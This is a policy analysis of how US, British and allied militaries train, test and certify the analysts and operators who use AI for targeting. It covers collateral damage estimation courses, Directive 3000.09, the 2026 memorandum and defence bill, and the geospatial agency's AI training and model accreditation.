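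Even with a correctly chosen density, the method doesn't account for pedestrians, passing cars, malfunctioning weapons or secondary explosions, such as a fuel tank blowing up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn analysts and commanders not to treat the numbers as "ground truth".

Students learn all this in a five-day, 40-hour course. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) sets aside 18.5 of those hours for lectures and 12 for practical work. Eleven schools teach the course, including a NATO centre in Britain and schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands, and all must use the same lessons. Students take a one-hour written exam and a practical exam that lasts 90 minutes with an electronic worksheet or 105 with a calculator. They need 80 percent on each, and a student who fails either one must repeat the course rather than retake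 the exam.

The qualification never expires, but a graduate also needs certification from the unit before making estimates for real strikes. Under the Joint Chiefs' 2015 rules, the unit checks that the analyst has graduated, can use the office's tools and has made accurate estimates under a certified analyst's supervision. Units that support a combatant command must also teach the policies and rules of engagement for that theatre. An analyst who makes no estimates for twelve months has to recertify. The Joint Chiefs issued a newer edition in July 2024, so details like the twelve-month limit may have changed. The 2015 edition also swapped the meanings of "qualified" and "certified", which matters when reading older personnel records.

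The U.S. Air Force lets each major command decide how much CDE practice to require. Waiving that practice also takes approval from a lower level of command than waiving TCM practice does.

Requirements loosen further when time is short. If a target appears suddenly, a forward observer, an air controller on the ground or the aircrew may make a "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode with more opportunity for risk, and want at least one certified analyst somewhere in the chain that approves the attack. That analyst need not be the person who makes the estimate, so at level 4, where the consequences are most serious, the person doing the task may have the weakest formal credentials.

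### Why these two tasks

The Joint Chiefs say CDE requires careful training and certification because civilian harm poses a strategic risk to the US government. A wrong coordinate can cause the same kind of harm, so both certificates exist partly because mistakes can have serious consequences.

It cannot be the whole reason. In a footnote to the five questions, the Joint Chiefs write that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. The CDE analyst must confirm that somebody has identified the target, and stop if nobody has, but does not repeat the identification. An analyst who scores 100 percent on both exams can therefore still produce a flawless estimate for an attack on the wrong building. The 2015 edition reworded the first question to make the analyst's role clearer.

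Target coordinate mensuration (TCM) and collateral damage estimation (CDE) both have a fixed method, standard data and answers that an instructor can mark, which target identification mostly lacks. These features probably explain why the two tasks require certificates at least as well as the danger of mistakes does. Imagery analysts have a separate scheme, run by the geospatial agency, but the two best-defined standards for targeteers cover the two judgements that are easiest to mark.

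### What an examiner can compare an answer with

Coordinate measurement is close to ideal for testing. An examiner can compare an analyst's position for a roof corner with a more accurate one already on record, and the difference is the analyst's error in metres. Two examiners will get the same result, and the test works equally well on a beginner, a veteran or a piece of software. However, it requires points with known positions, such as those used in training. A point measured for a real operation has no reference position unless someone measures it again, so operational work keeps an analyst in practice but may not reveal a decline in accuracy.

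CDE offers a weaker check. The examiner's answer is what the official method gives for a set of inputs, so the exam shows whether a student follows the method, but not whether the method predicts real casualties. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the process if American forces are systematically underestimating civilian casualties. In that case, every analyst with a perfect score would share the same error until the process was recalibrated. Testing the method would take careful casualty counts after a long series of strikes, because an estimate of two casualties for a single strike might be reasonable even if five people died.

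The judgements that AI now assists are spread across this range.

| Judgement | What an examiner could compare it with | What the comparison would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a roof corner | A more accurate measurement | Whether it is the right roof |
| Collateral damage estimate | The official method's result for the same inputs | How many people a strike would really hurt |
| Type of vehicle in an image | Images of vehicles identified by other means | Decoys and vehicles absent from the test |
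| Whether a summary omitted a vital report | A file in which the examiner planted the report | Which report will turn out to be vital next time |
| Whether a building is still in military use | Past cases that later evidence settled | The state of this building today |
| Whether the expected harm is excessive | Nothing except other people's reasoning | Most of the question |

The building is the hardest case analysts routinely face. Suppose the launcher left the harbour shed in spring and a fishing cooperative moved in, but the database entry dates from winter and still lists a military site. If examiners use the database as their answer key, they will give full marks to an analyst who copies the entry and mark down one who sees nets drying outside and reports that the site is now civilian.

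The Joint Chiefs' procedure for protected sites shows how such entries can become outdated. When a hospital or school loses its protection because the enemy is using it, staff add a second, "hostile" code to the record beside the protected one. The Joint Chiefs then recommend periodic reviews. If the site shows no sign of returning to its old function within twelve months, commands should work to remove the protected entry, leaving only the military target, though intelligence staff should keep the removed site under review. The procedure depends on someone checking the site again. An exam can use old cases whose true answers later emerged, but a good score on those is little evidence of whether an analyst will ask for a new image of the shed on a busy night.

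### When software produces the number

The Air Force instruction does not mention AI, although the Air Force issued it three months after American forces began using Maven against Iran. It does call for training and automation to work with those of the other services. The Joint Targeting School's syllabus does not mention AI either. It includes an hour on automated CDE programs, but students take that lesson after the exams and do not need it to qualify.

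For ordinary software, the joint rules of 2015 sensibly have one body approve the tool and another approve the person who uses it. A technical group that studies weapon effects must accredit any tool that estimates how far walls and terrain shield people, because common line-of-sight programs may get this wrong. The unit then checks that the analyst is proficient with the tools in its own office. The services could treat an AI model the same way, although a model that a company updates every few weeks would need approval far more often than a table of blast radii.

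At present, the certificate is evidence of less than a commander might assume. If an AI tool proposes a coordinate for the shed and a certified analyst approves it, her certificate is evidence that she could measure that roof herself, but not that she did or that she would notice if the tool had chosen the roof next door. The same problem arises when software picks the building type and population density for an estimate, because she knows how to multiply the numbers but the software made the choice most likely to be wrong.

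Manual skill is still worth having. Someone who has measured hundreds of roofs may see at once that a height looks odd, and she can measure the point again if she doubts the tool. But measuring again takes time, and automation may erode the skill. The Air Force counts measuring operational points as practice, but its instruction does not specify whether approving a machine's measurement also counts, and a busy unit has every reason to count it. The twelve-month rule for CDE has the same gap, because an analyst could approve automated estimates every day for years without working one out by hand.

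The strongest practical argument for extending the existing certificates is that they already have accredited schools, a shared file of exam questions, audits, and a registry of who holds each certificate. The Army Multi-Domain Targeting Center's *Target Material Production Certification (TMP)* already certifies people on "specific tools and methods", so it could include a new test for a new tool. The Joint Targeting School could move its automation lesson ahead of the exams and add questions about it to the shared file. A separate AI certificate would take longer to build and might teach the software apart from the task.

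Critics of that approach could reply that the exams measure the wrong skill. A single pass mark has the same weakness as the accuracy score in the launcher example. If examiners moved 10 of 50 AI-generated coordinates, a student who approved all 50 without looking would score 80 percent, which is a pass under the Joint Targeting School's standard for CDE.

Scoring the planted errors separately solves this, but it makes the exam much longer. A student who on average catches only three errors in four would still catch all ten about 6 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that a student catches at least 95 percent of errors, an examiner would have to plant 59 and see the student miss none. The whole CDE course has 28 practical exercises. Checking a finished answer is quicker than working one out, so testing 59 is possible, but the examiners would also have to include many correct answers,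 or students would learn to reject everything.

Testing analysts with planted errors seems worthwhile for coordinates, because the correct answers are known, examiners can move a point by a known distance, and a missed error could kill people. A reasonable certificate would combine this test with a minimum number of points measured by hand each year. CDE could follow, provided that the planted errors include a wrong building type or an out-of-date population density as well as arithmetic mistakes, which software is least likely to make.

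The approach works much less well for identification, which the Joint Chiefs, in their own footnote, blame for most incidents. If the services only added an AI module to the current certificates, a commander would see "certified analyst" next to a target and might wrongly assume that the certificate covered identifying the building. Even without an answer key, examiners can grade what an analyst does before approving a target, such as whether she looks at the date of the image, finds out who last checked the record, and asks for a new picture when the old one is from winter. They could also plant a stale record in an exercise and see who notices. However, these tests would measure the habit under exam conditions, when people check most carefully.

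## What US and British rules demand of operators

US analysts who estimate civilian harm have to score 80 percent on two exams and then satisfy a supervisor, but the rules on weapons with automated functions set no minimum score for the people who use them. The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It requires the armed forces to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

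The directive classifies weapons by what they can do once activated. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but a whole class of target, such as a model of tank, does not. A homing missile fired at the launcher in the harbour shed would be semi-autonomous, while a drone sent along the coast to find and attack any launcher would be autonomous. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

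### The duty to train and certify

The under secretary for personnel sets policy on how individuals, units and staffs train with these weapons. Each service writes the training, doctrine and procedures for its own systems. Combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or a field such as cyber, must use a weapon consistently with its design, its testing and its operators' training. A commander who orders a crew to use a mode the crew has never practised would seem to break that rule.

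The directive also requires the interface to show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take, give clear feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Such an interface might have helped the tactical director whose order to make Patriot launchers ready caused a launch in 2003. But the interface need only be "readily understandable to trained operators", so a confusing screen can pass if a course explains it, and the strength of the requirement depends on the quality of that course.

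Paragraph 2.9 contains the most direct duty, requiring the services to "certify that operators have been trained" to exercise appropriate judgment and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The service certifies only the training, so it could truthfully certify a weapon crew that attended every lesson and learned little. By contrast, a unit that certifies a CDE analyst has seen her produce accurate estimates under supervision. The wording could also mean that operators have been trained "to exercise" judgment only once they can do it, but paragraph 2.9 does not require a test of that ability.

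The next clause requires the services to review their training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. This includes knowledge of how the system fails, which the Patriot crews lacked. However, the required review doesn't assess individual proficiency, and the directive sets no interval for reviewing the training or retesting operators. It also requires certification only for operators, although commanders need the same understanding.

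The directive is more demanding about weapons testing and reliability. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for "workforce certification processes" for the staff who test and evaluate these weapons. The same official oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the autonomy itself, but there is no equivalent threshold for the crew.

### Which weapons get a second look

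Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter operational use. At the second review, the under secretaries for policy and acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must verify that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. They must also verify that operators and commanders use the training. The demonstration requirement is stronger than paragraph 2.9, because a demonstration should produce evidence. However, it does not specify who takes part, and a hand-picked test crew could succeed where an ordinary crew would not.

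Many weapons are exempt from this review. The table applies the directive to four cases.

| System and use | Senior review | What the directive requires for operators |
|---|---|---|
| A homing missile fired at a launcher that an operator has chosen | None | Training, which the service certifies |
| An air-defence system that can fire by itself at missiles heading for a staffed base, while an operator can stop it | None | The same |
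| A drone that searches a coast for launchers and attacks what it finds | Before development and before fielding | The same, and three officials verify that the training is adequate and in use |
| Headquarters software that recommends targets to a person | Probably none | Probably nothing |

The duty towards operators is the same for all three weapons. Only the amount of outside checking changes, and it depends mainly on how much the weapon does by itself and whether it is defending something. The number of people a mistake could kill matters much less, even though a semi-autonomous missile can destroy a crowded building as thoroughly as an autonomous drone.

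Directive 3000.09 requires safety features, controls and testing to be consistent with "the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". It never applies that phrase to operator training. A service may train the crews of more dangerous weapons for longer, but the directive does not require it to.

The exemption for air defence has a sensible basis, because incoming missiles leave little time to react and the targets are supposed to be objects rather than people. But a Patriot battery defending a base appears to fit the exemption, and its crew has to do the kind of supervision that Hawley came to doubt anyone could do reliably.

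A weapon's category can also depend on how people use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. In 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack. If the military intends to use such a drone only that way, it counts as semi-autonomous and does not need senior review. The operator's willingness to reject a bad target then matters a great deal, because it is part of the reason for the lighter review.

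The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover paragraph 2.9, so the service must still train its operators and certify that it has done so. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver and explain the reason and the expected duration.

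### Software that only proposes a target

Directive 3000.09 excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", along with unarmed platforms such as surveillance drones. It defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system. In the harbour case, that definition covers the pilot who releases the bomb, but not the imagery analyst who accepts the yellow box around a truck or the targeteer who measures the shed roof. The duty to certify training therefore applies to the pilot, who acts last and has the least time to ask whether the shed still holds a launcher.

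The exclusion is not entirely clear. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers software that finds potential targets, points them out to an operator and ranks selected targets. The Pentagon's dictionary also defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons plus the equipment, services and people needed to make them work. A lawyer could argue that a program that sends an approved target straight to a launcher is part of the weapon. The argument would be much weaker for a language model that summarizes reports in an office, even if its summary is the reason a target was chosen.

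*Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that officials still apply the directive to the drone or missile, although the software directing it increasingly makes the important decisions. The paper proposes redefining an autonomous weapon system as any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would cover a program that commands a swarm, but not clearly a decision-support system that shows a commander three options and waits, because a person still intervenes. The paper also proposes extending the directive to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader than its own definition.

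If targeting software falls outside Directive 3000.09, its users still have to obey the law of war, and some need the certificates for measuring coordinates and estimating civilian harm. But the directive would not require anyone to certify that they understand the software.

### The 2026 memorandum

President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. No replacement had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

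The memorandum also gave the director of national intelligence and the secretary of defense 120 days to develop an "AI for National Security Curriculum". Relevant personnel are to learn to use AI in line with official guidance and to keep up with what the newest systems can and cannot do. The curriculum covers analysts and staff officers as well as weapon crews, so it is broader than the directive, but it is also general. A course on the state of AI might teach an analyst that detection models make mistakes without teaching her that the model she uses confuses refrigerated trucks with launchers.

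The memorandum sets no pass mark for the curriculum and does not require more of people whose mistakes would do more harm. It also gives the Pentagon and the intelligence director the same 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating the AI systems themselves.

The order rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had issued in October 2024, and its associated guidance. The framework that accompanied the Biden memorandum devoted one of its four parts to training and accountability. Agencies therefore lost one source of training requirements as they gained another. Whether operators will be better prepared depends on what the new curriculum contains.

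A separate Pentagon project may affect how long operators stay in the job. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a 30 November memo about a planned headquarters for drones and other uncrewed systems. The memo set 4 December as the date for directing the services on robotics career fields and ratings. Hawley wanted a career path that kept Patriot operators at the console, and a robotics career field could offer drone operators something similar. As reported, the memo sets no skill standard for drone operators.

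### Human judgment in the defence bill

Congress has tried to close the gap in scope through the annual defence authorisation bill. Section 1513, as summarised in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would extend Pentagon policy to AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, this would include target development and weaponeering (matching weapons to targets), which are the jobs of the analyst and the targeteer in the harbour case.

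Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. Software may account for the same factors, but a planner can hardly see how it reached its answer. This is a good reason to include planning tools. It also suggests that their users need new skills, since one person may now have to notice errors that several specialists used to catch. The summary of section 1513 calls for requirements on approval, testing, human involvement and several other matters. It does not list operator training, although the Pentagon could include it under human involvement.

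The Senate's version would instead bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A more specific draft from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would require the Pentagon to categorise each autonomous weapon or AI capability by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to its own personnel and to civilians. Of the American proposals, this comes closest to setting stricter requirements for human involvement where mistakes would be more serious. However, it grades only how much a person must decide, so a service could still assign a demanding decision to someone with little preparation.

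None of this was law by early December. The House passed its bill in July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers published versions that day and had not settled all their differences. The final act may therefore treat human judgment differently from the summer drafts.

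### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain's main policy for military AI is Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI (version 1.1, November 2024). It covers AI across defence, whether or not a program counts as part of a weapon, so it applies both to an analyst using AI to sort reports and to a crew using it to guide a missile.

An article on The Cove compares the phrases that governments and alliances use. It gives the British standard under JSP 936 as "appropriate human oversight", while the Ministry of Defence's broader policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". "Oversight" could describe a supervisor watching a nearly automatic process, whereas "control" suggests someone who can change the result. These jobs require different training, as the comparison between operating and supervising Patriot showed.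 Neither phrase specifies how proficient a person must be.

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility for decisions, but they set no training requirement for the people responsible.

The clearest international commitment on training is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and Britain and Australia endorsed. Endorsing states undertake to train the people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make sound judgments in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. This commitment covers commanders as well as operators, and decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it avoids two of the gaps in Directive 3000.09.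 But the declaration is not legally binding, and each state decides for itself when its people understand enough.

In Australia the debate is still about which standard to adopt. The article on The Cove treats this as a question of command responsibility, since a commander may have to answer for a strike that an algorithm helped to plan. The commander's competence therefore matters, because an officer who cannot tell when a recommendation is weak will find it hard to exercise judgment under any of these standards.

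### Is "trained" a measurable standard?

Directive 3000.09 does not define "trained". One service could give its drone operators 40 hours of instruction and fail anyone who accepts more than one false target in 20, while another could show its operators slides for an afternoon. Both could sign the statement that paragraph 2.9 requires, though the first service's operators would probably be much safer. The Air Force's definition of proficiency at least lists speed, accuracy and safety as the things to measure.

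The services can set figures such as test scores in their own manuals, and a directive at this level is not meant to contain them all. But paragraph 2.9 does not require a service to raise a standard that is too low, as the Army's was for Patriot crews before 2003.

The services also do most of the checking themselves. The Pentagon's director of operational testing evaluates weapons, and because the directive lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure, a good test could expose poor training. But each test assesses the system with a particular crew, and later crews may be less proficient. The three senior officials review training only for weapons that need their approval, and outsiders learn little about how strict those reviews are. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson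 declined to discuss the review process for any particular weapon.

Supporters of the flexible wording have a strong case that the right amount of human judgment depends on the setting, as the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016, according to Just Security. A ship's crew facing a missile has seconds to respond, so it uses most of its judgment in deciding when to switch the gun to automatic. The operator of a drone circling a harbour may have an hour to study one building. A fixed rule strict enough for the drone could leave the ship defenceless. Technology also changes faster than rules, and Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy could be out of date within six months.

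Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that it was drafted to adapt to new technology. He expects the military to keep insisting on reliable weapons, but he would welcome a law that makes people central to decisions about force. A Pentagon official told the same outlet that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the operator and the chain of command. That makes the vague training standard harder to defend, because operators may be held responsible for machine errors they were never trained to recognise.

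*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no definition and that the Pentagon can rewrite its directive without a vote in Congress. The Senate bill would put the same words into a statute, so the Pentagon could no longer change the requirement on its own, but the phrase would still be undefined.

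The argument for flexibility applies less well to competence. How much a person should decide depends on the situation, but a service can still specify how well an operator must perform in the situations it expects her to face. A revised directive could keep the word "appropriate" and require a written standard for each system and role, covering false acceptances, false rejections, the time allowed and the interval between tests. An office outside the service could check the results, and the figures could stay classified where releasing them would help an enemy. Testing for rare errors takes many trials, and crews have other work to do. The services could therefore begin with roles at level 4 and with the people who nominate targets at level 3, because a weapon crew may have no time to find mistakes in the nominations.

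## How the US geospatial agency certifies analysts who use AI

Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover imagery analysts who accept or reject the yellow boxes on a Maven screen. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which manages US geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), or intelligence drawn from imagery and maps, is largely responsible for their training and exams. NGA has also run the computer-vision part of Maven since 2023. It teaches people to use AI responsibly, certifies them as analysts and accredits some of the models that draw the boxes.

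### A course for developers and a course for users

The responsible-use course is called GEOINT Responsible AI Training, or GREAT. Anna Rubinstein, the agency's first chief of responsible AI, led its creation after running testing and evaluation for Maven. The developer version opened in April 2024 and the user version in May, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly*. NGA (2024) described these as pilot classes and said the agency planned to eventually open the training to anyone in the national geospatial system who codes or uses such AI.

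Rubinstein described lessons that follow an AI system from requirements, through data and models, to deployment. In the final exercise, students join an AI red team, a group that looks for a system's faults. Colleagues bring them concerns about a model. The exercise has three rounds, and each adds a "plot twist".

NGA says each version covers the challenges its audience faces, but it has not published a syllabus for either. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* adds that both groups will learn to assess risk, and that the law of armed conflict and the reduction of collateral damage will inform the training. Rubinstein's outline seems closer to the work of a developer, who chooses training images and tests, than to that of a user, who has to decide whether to believe a particular label.

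At the end of the certification, NGA asks everyone to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. It has not published the pledge's wording, a pass mark or how instructors grade the exercise. A signed pledge might help a supervisor hold someone to account later, but it doesn't show that the person is skilled.

Mark Munsell, who headed the agency's data and digital innovation directorate, told DefenseScoop that NGA was pursuing the effort because the White House and the Defense Department had said it should. He also expected the tools to become much more powerful and worried that others could turn them against the United States. Rubinstein's reason was that AI can mislead people, so they need to understand where it will fail to know where to look for problems.

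Munsell compared this work to NGA's long-standing practice of qualifying people to measure target coordinates. The comparison is demanding because an examiner can score a coordinate by its error in metres, and NGA has not published an equivalent measure for GREAT.

### Whether GREAT became mandatory

In 2024 Munsell's directorate required its staff to take the GREAT course, which was optional for everyone else at NGA. Rubinstein wanted to turn the course into a formal certification and to let NGA accredit other organisations to teach their own versions.

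By June 2026, the agency required all employees to take training in AI and data management, and new hires also had to "prove some capability" in both, according to Rear Admiral Michael Baker, its associate operations director. Defense One's *Want to join NGA?* (2026), which reports his remarks, does not mention GREAT, so the compulsory training may be a different course.

In June 2026, the agency's web page still described GREAT as a certification it was "establishing". The director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, told Congress in April that NGA was hiring and "upskilling" people for AI-assisted work, but she did not mention GREAT (*Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, 2026). In May she promised AI literacy for every employee, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). GREAT may have become part of that larger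 effort, or it may have stalled.

NGA has not published how many people have completed GREAT. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). NGA has roughly 14,500 employees and contractors, so at least 5,500 of those users must have worked elsewhere and would not have completed GREAT even if everyone at NGA had. Maven operators have separate training.

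The Defense Department is also developing required AI training for its personnel, which an official called "very basic" (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*).

### Certificates for analysts, accreditation for models

NGA's older scheme, the GEOINT Professional Certification, tests people on geospatial intelligence work. NGA (2025) announced the scheme's 25,000th award in March 2025 and reported 11 accredited certificates, one in fundamentals and ten in specialities. Candidates must pass Fundamentals first, so anyone with a speciality certificate holds at least two awards, and fewer than 25,000 people are certified. The scheme covers Defense Department civilians, service members and contractors in geospatial jobs.

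NGA's *GEOINT Professional Certification* (2026) explains how the agency decides what to test. In 2010, the agency identified the ten specialities and analysed the tasks in each. It now plans a similar analysis for Fundamentals. Experts will revise a list of tasks and skills, then working analysts will rate the importance of each and identify the knowledge and skills a newcomer needs on the first day.

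This ties the exam to the work analysts do, but the exam can lag behind changes in that work. NGA finished reviewing the Fundamentals content in 2026, and the review's public summary does not mention AI. If analysts now spend much of the day checking machine detections, the planned survey would be an obvious way to add that task to the exam.

In August 2024, NGA launched a pilot to accredit the models themselves, called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). It evaluates "the methodology and robustness" of how a team develops and tests a model. NGA also set criteria for model cards, short documents in which developers record how they built a model, how well it did in tests and where it is weak. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one used in NGA Maven and one from another part of the intelligence community. In 2026 it ran an accreditation campaign for industry until 21 July.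 According to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026), NGA's deputy director said the agency had neither the time nor the expertise to build the most advanced models from scratch.

Whitworth justified both schemes by the need for positive identification, which means establishing that an object is what a commander believes it to be. A mistake could require an apology "on behalf of our nation or an alliance", he said in DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). He also saw standards as a way to delegate, since certified analysts could identify targets without a supervisor "standing over" them and accreditation would let other organisations develop their own models.

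Delegation is hard to avoid at this scale. Whitworth spoke of millions of detections a day. Even two million would be about 138 a day for every person at the agency, including employees who aren't analysts.

### One vehicle outside the shed

Suppose an accredited model labels a vehicle outside a harbour shed as a missile launcher. The analyst reviewing the label holds an imagery certificate and has completed GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT).

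| Approval | What it tells a commander about this detection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AGAIM, for the model | The developers built and tested the model by a sound method | Whether this coast resembles the test images, and whether this label is right |
| GEOINT Professional Certification, for the analyst | She has passed exams on geospatial work | Whether she knows this model's typical mistakes, and how carefully she checks late in a shift |
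| GREAT, for the user | She has studied the risks of AI and promised to use it responsibly | Whether she can tell a launcher from a refrigerated truck |

A model that tests well can still be much less reliable in some places than in others. Suppose it recognises 95 percent of launchers and mistakes 1 percent of refrigerated trucks for launchers. At a depot with 200 launchers and 200 trucks, it would correctly label 190 launchers and mistake two trucks for launchers. On a fishing coast with 20 launchers and 2,000 trucks, it would correctly label 19 launchers and mistake 20 trucks for launchers. The accreditation would be the same in both places, but an analyst who accepted every launcher label on the coast would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

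NGA has published no evidence that it tests an analyst and a model together before approving either. It should know how to do this, since Rubinstein told DefenseScoop that at Maven she had worked out how to test "human-machine teams" as well as models. The planted-error test that suits coordinates could also work here, using images that an accredited model has already labelled.

AGAIM also does not cover how much authority a model should have. "We're not addressing autonomy necessarily," Whitworth said, according to Federal News Network (2024). The same accredited model could therefore help an analyst sort images at level 2 or contribute to a nomination for attack at level 3.

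### What the wider intelligence rules require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets policy for all American intelligence agencies. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive signed that January, makes staff accountable for any analysis or decision that draws on AI. They must understand the appropriate use of each AI tool they work with and be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings when appropriate.

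These duties cover the decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out. Their wording on skill is also stronger, because agency heads must ensure that their workforce "has" the AI knowledge and skills it needs, whereas under Directive 3000.09 the services certify that operators "have been trained". But ODNI left the list of skills for each role to later work, and its directive doesn't require a test. An agency might claim that its analysts can reject a label because the screen has a reject button, even if they don't know enough to use it.

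The directive also requires agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies can withhold the notice for operational or security reasons. If the harbour detection carried a watermark, the targeteer would at least know to ask whether a person had checked the label.

The standards for analytic work are older and do not mention AI. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015) tells analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from judgement, consider alternatives and express likelihood in fixed terms, such as "very likely" for 80 to 95 percent and "roughly even chance" for 45 to 55 percent.

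Those terms are easy to misapply to a model's output. Suppose the screen shows a confidence score of 90 percent beside the vehicle, and trucks and launchers on this coast typically get the same score. An analyst who treated the score as a probability would write "very likely" in a report. But only 19 of the 39 labels are correct, so without other evidence the right phrase is "roughly even chance".

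ODNI requires agencies to grade finished reports against these standards, and a later amendment added annual training for analysts. Because the reports are real work, grading them is a better check on performance than a course. However, a reviewer could give a high grade to a well-argued report about the launcher without opening the image.

Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) compared AI's work with two of the standards and called for updating ICD 203 to clarify "who owns the analysis". ICD 505 settled that question five months later by leaving responsibility with the staff, but ODNI did not add AI to the analytic standards. Federal News Network reported that ODNI did issue a separate standard in December 2024 on citing public and commercial information, including AI-powered services.

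President Trump's June 2026 memorandum made part of ICD 505 uncertain. The directive takes its minimum risk practices and restrictions on AI use from the Biden memorandum that Trump rescinded and the framework issued with it. The official page for the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* still listed the Biden framework in July, so an agency could reasonably be unsure which practices remained binding. The duties on accountability and workforce skills are in the directive's own text and do not depend on the rescinded memorandum. The Federation of American Scientists' list of directives still included ICD 505 in July.

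### Awareness or performance

From what NGA has disclosed, GREAT mainly builds awareness. The agency has published no measure of how fast, accurately or safely people work after finishing the course. In the terms used for targeteers, completing GREAT is closer to a qualification than a certification, because nothing public shows that it authorises anyone to do a particular task on real operations.

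Awareness is still useful. The Patriot crews in 2003 did not know that their software misclassified aircraft, and a course on how it failed might have made them more suspicious. The red-team exercise also resembles the training Hawley wanted, because the problem changes as students work on it. It could measure judgement if instructors scored each student's decisions against a prepared standard. Even then, it would test how well students advise colleagues about a model with problems, which is a different task from judging forty yellow boxes before the end of a shift.

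A general course also cannot teach the faults of every model, although ICD 505 expects staff to understand each tool they use. An examiner could use the model card to ask an analyst which vehicles a given model tends to confuse, then show her examples and see whether she catches the errors.

NGA also has to keep its analysts skilled enough to recognize when the software is wrong. DefenseScoop's *NGA taking cautious approach to AI adoption in human resources* (2026) reports that Sasha Muth, the agency's deputy director of human development, said her biggest fear was losing expertise within five years, because automation was removing the tasks through which people learned their trade. She was speaking at an event about AI in human resources, but the worry applies at least as well to imagery analysis. At a geospatial conference in May 2026, John Wilson of the University of Southern California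 asked how anyone would become a senior analyst if AI reduced the number of junior posts. CyberScoop's *Spy agency officials say job loss anxiety, moving fast ‘safely’ among top* reports that NGA planned to spend much of the year deciding when and how analysts should use AI and reconsidering what entry-level jobs require. A yearly test on images without machine labels would show whether analysts were losing the ability to interpret imagery unaided.

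NGA has published no evaluation of whether people who take GREAT catch more errors. A small trial could test this. If untrained analysts caught 60 percent of false labels and trained ones caught 70 percent, about 350 false labels per group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Thirty-five analysts in each group could each judge ten false labels mixed in with correct ones, though a careful study would use a somewhat larger sample because one person's answers tend to be similar. NGA would have to randomly choose who took the course first, because people who volunteer for a class on responsible AI may already be more likely to check for errors.

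## The Maven Smart System and its eight-hour operator course

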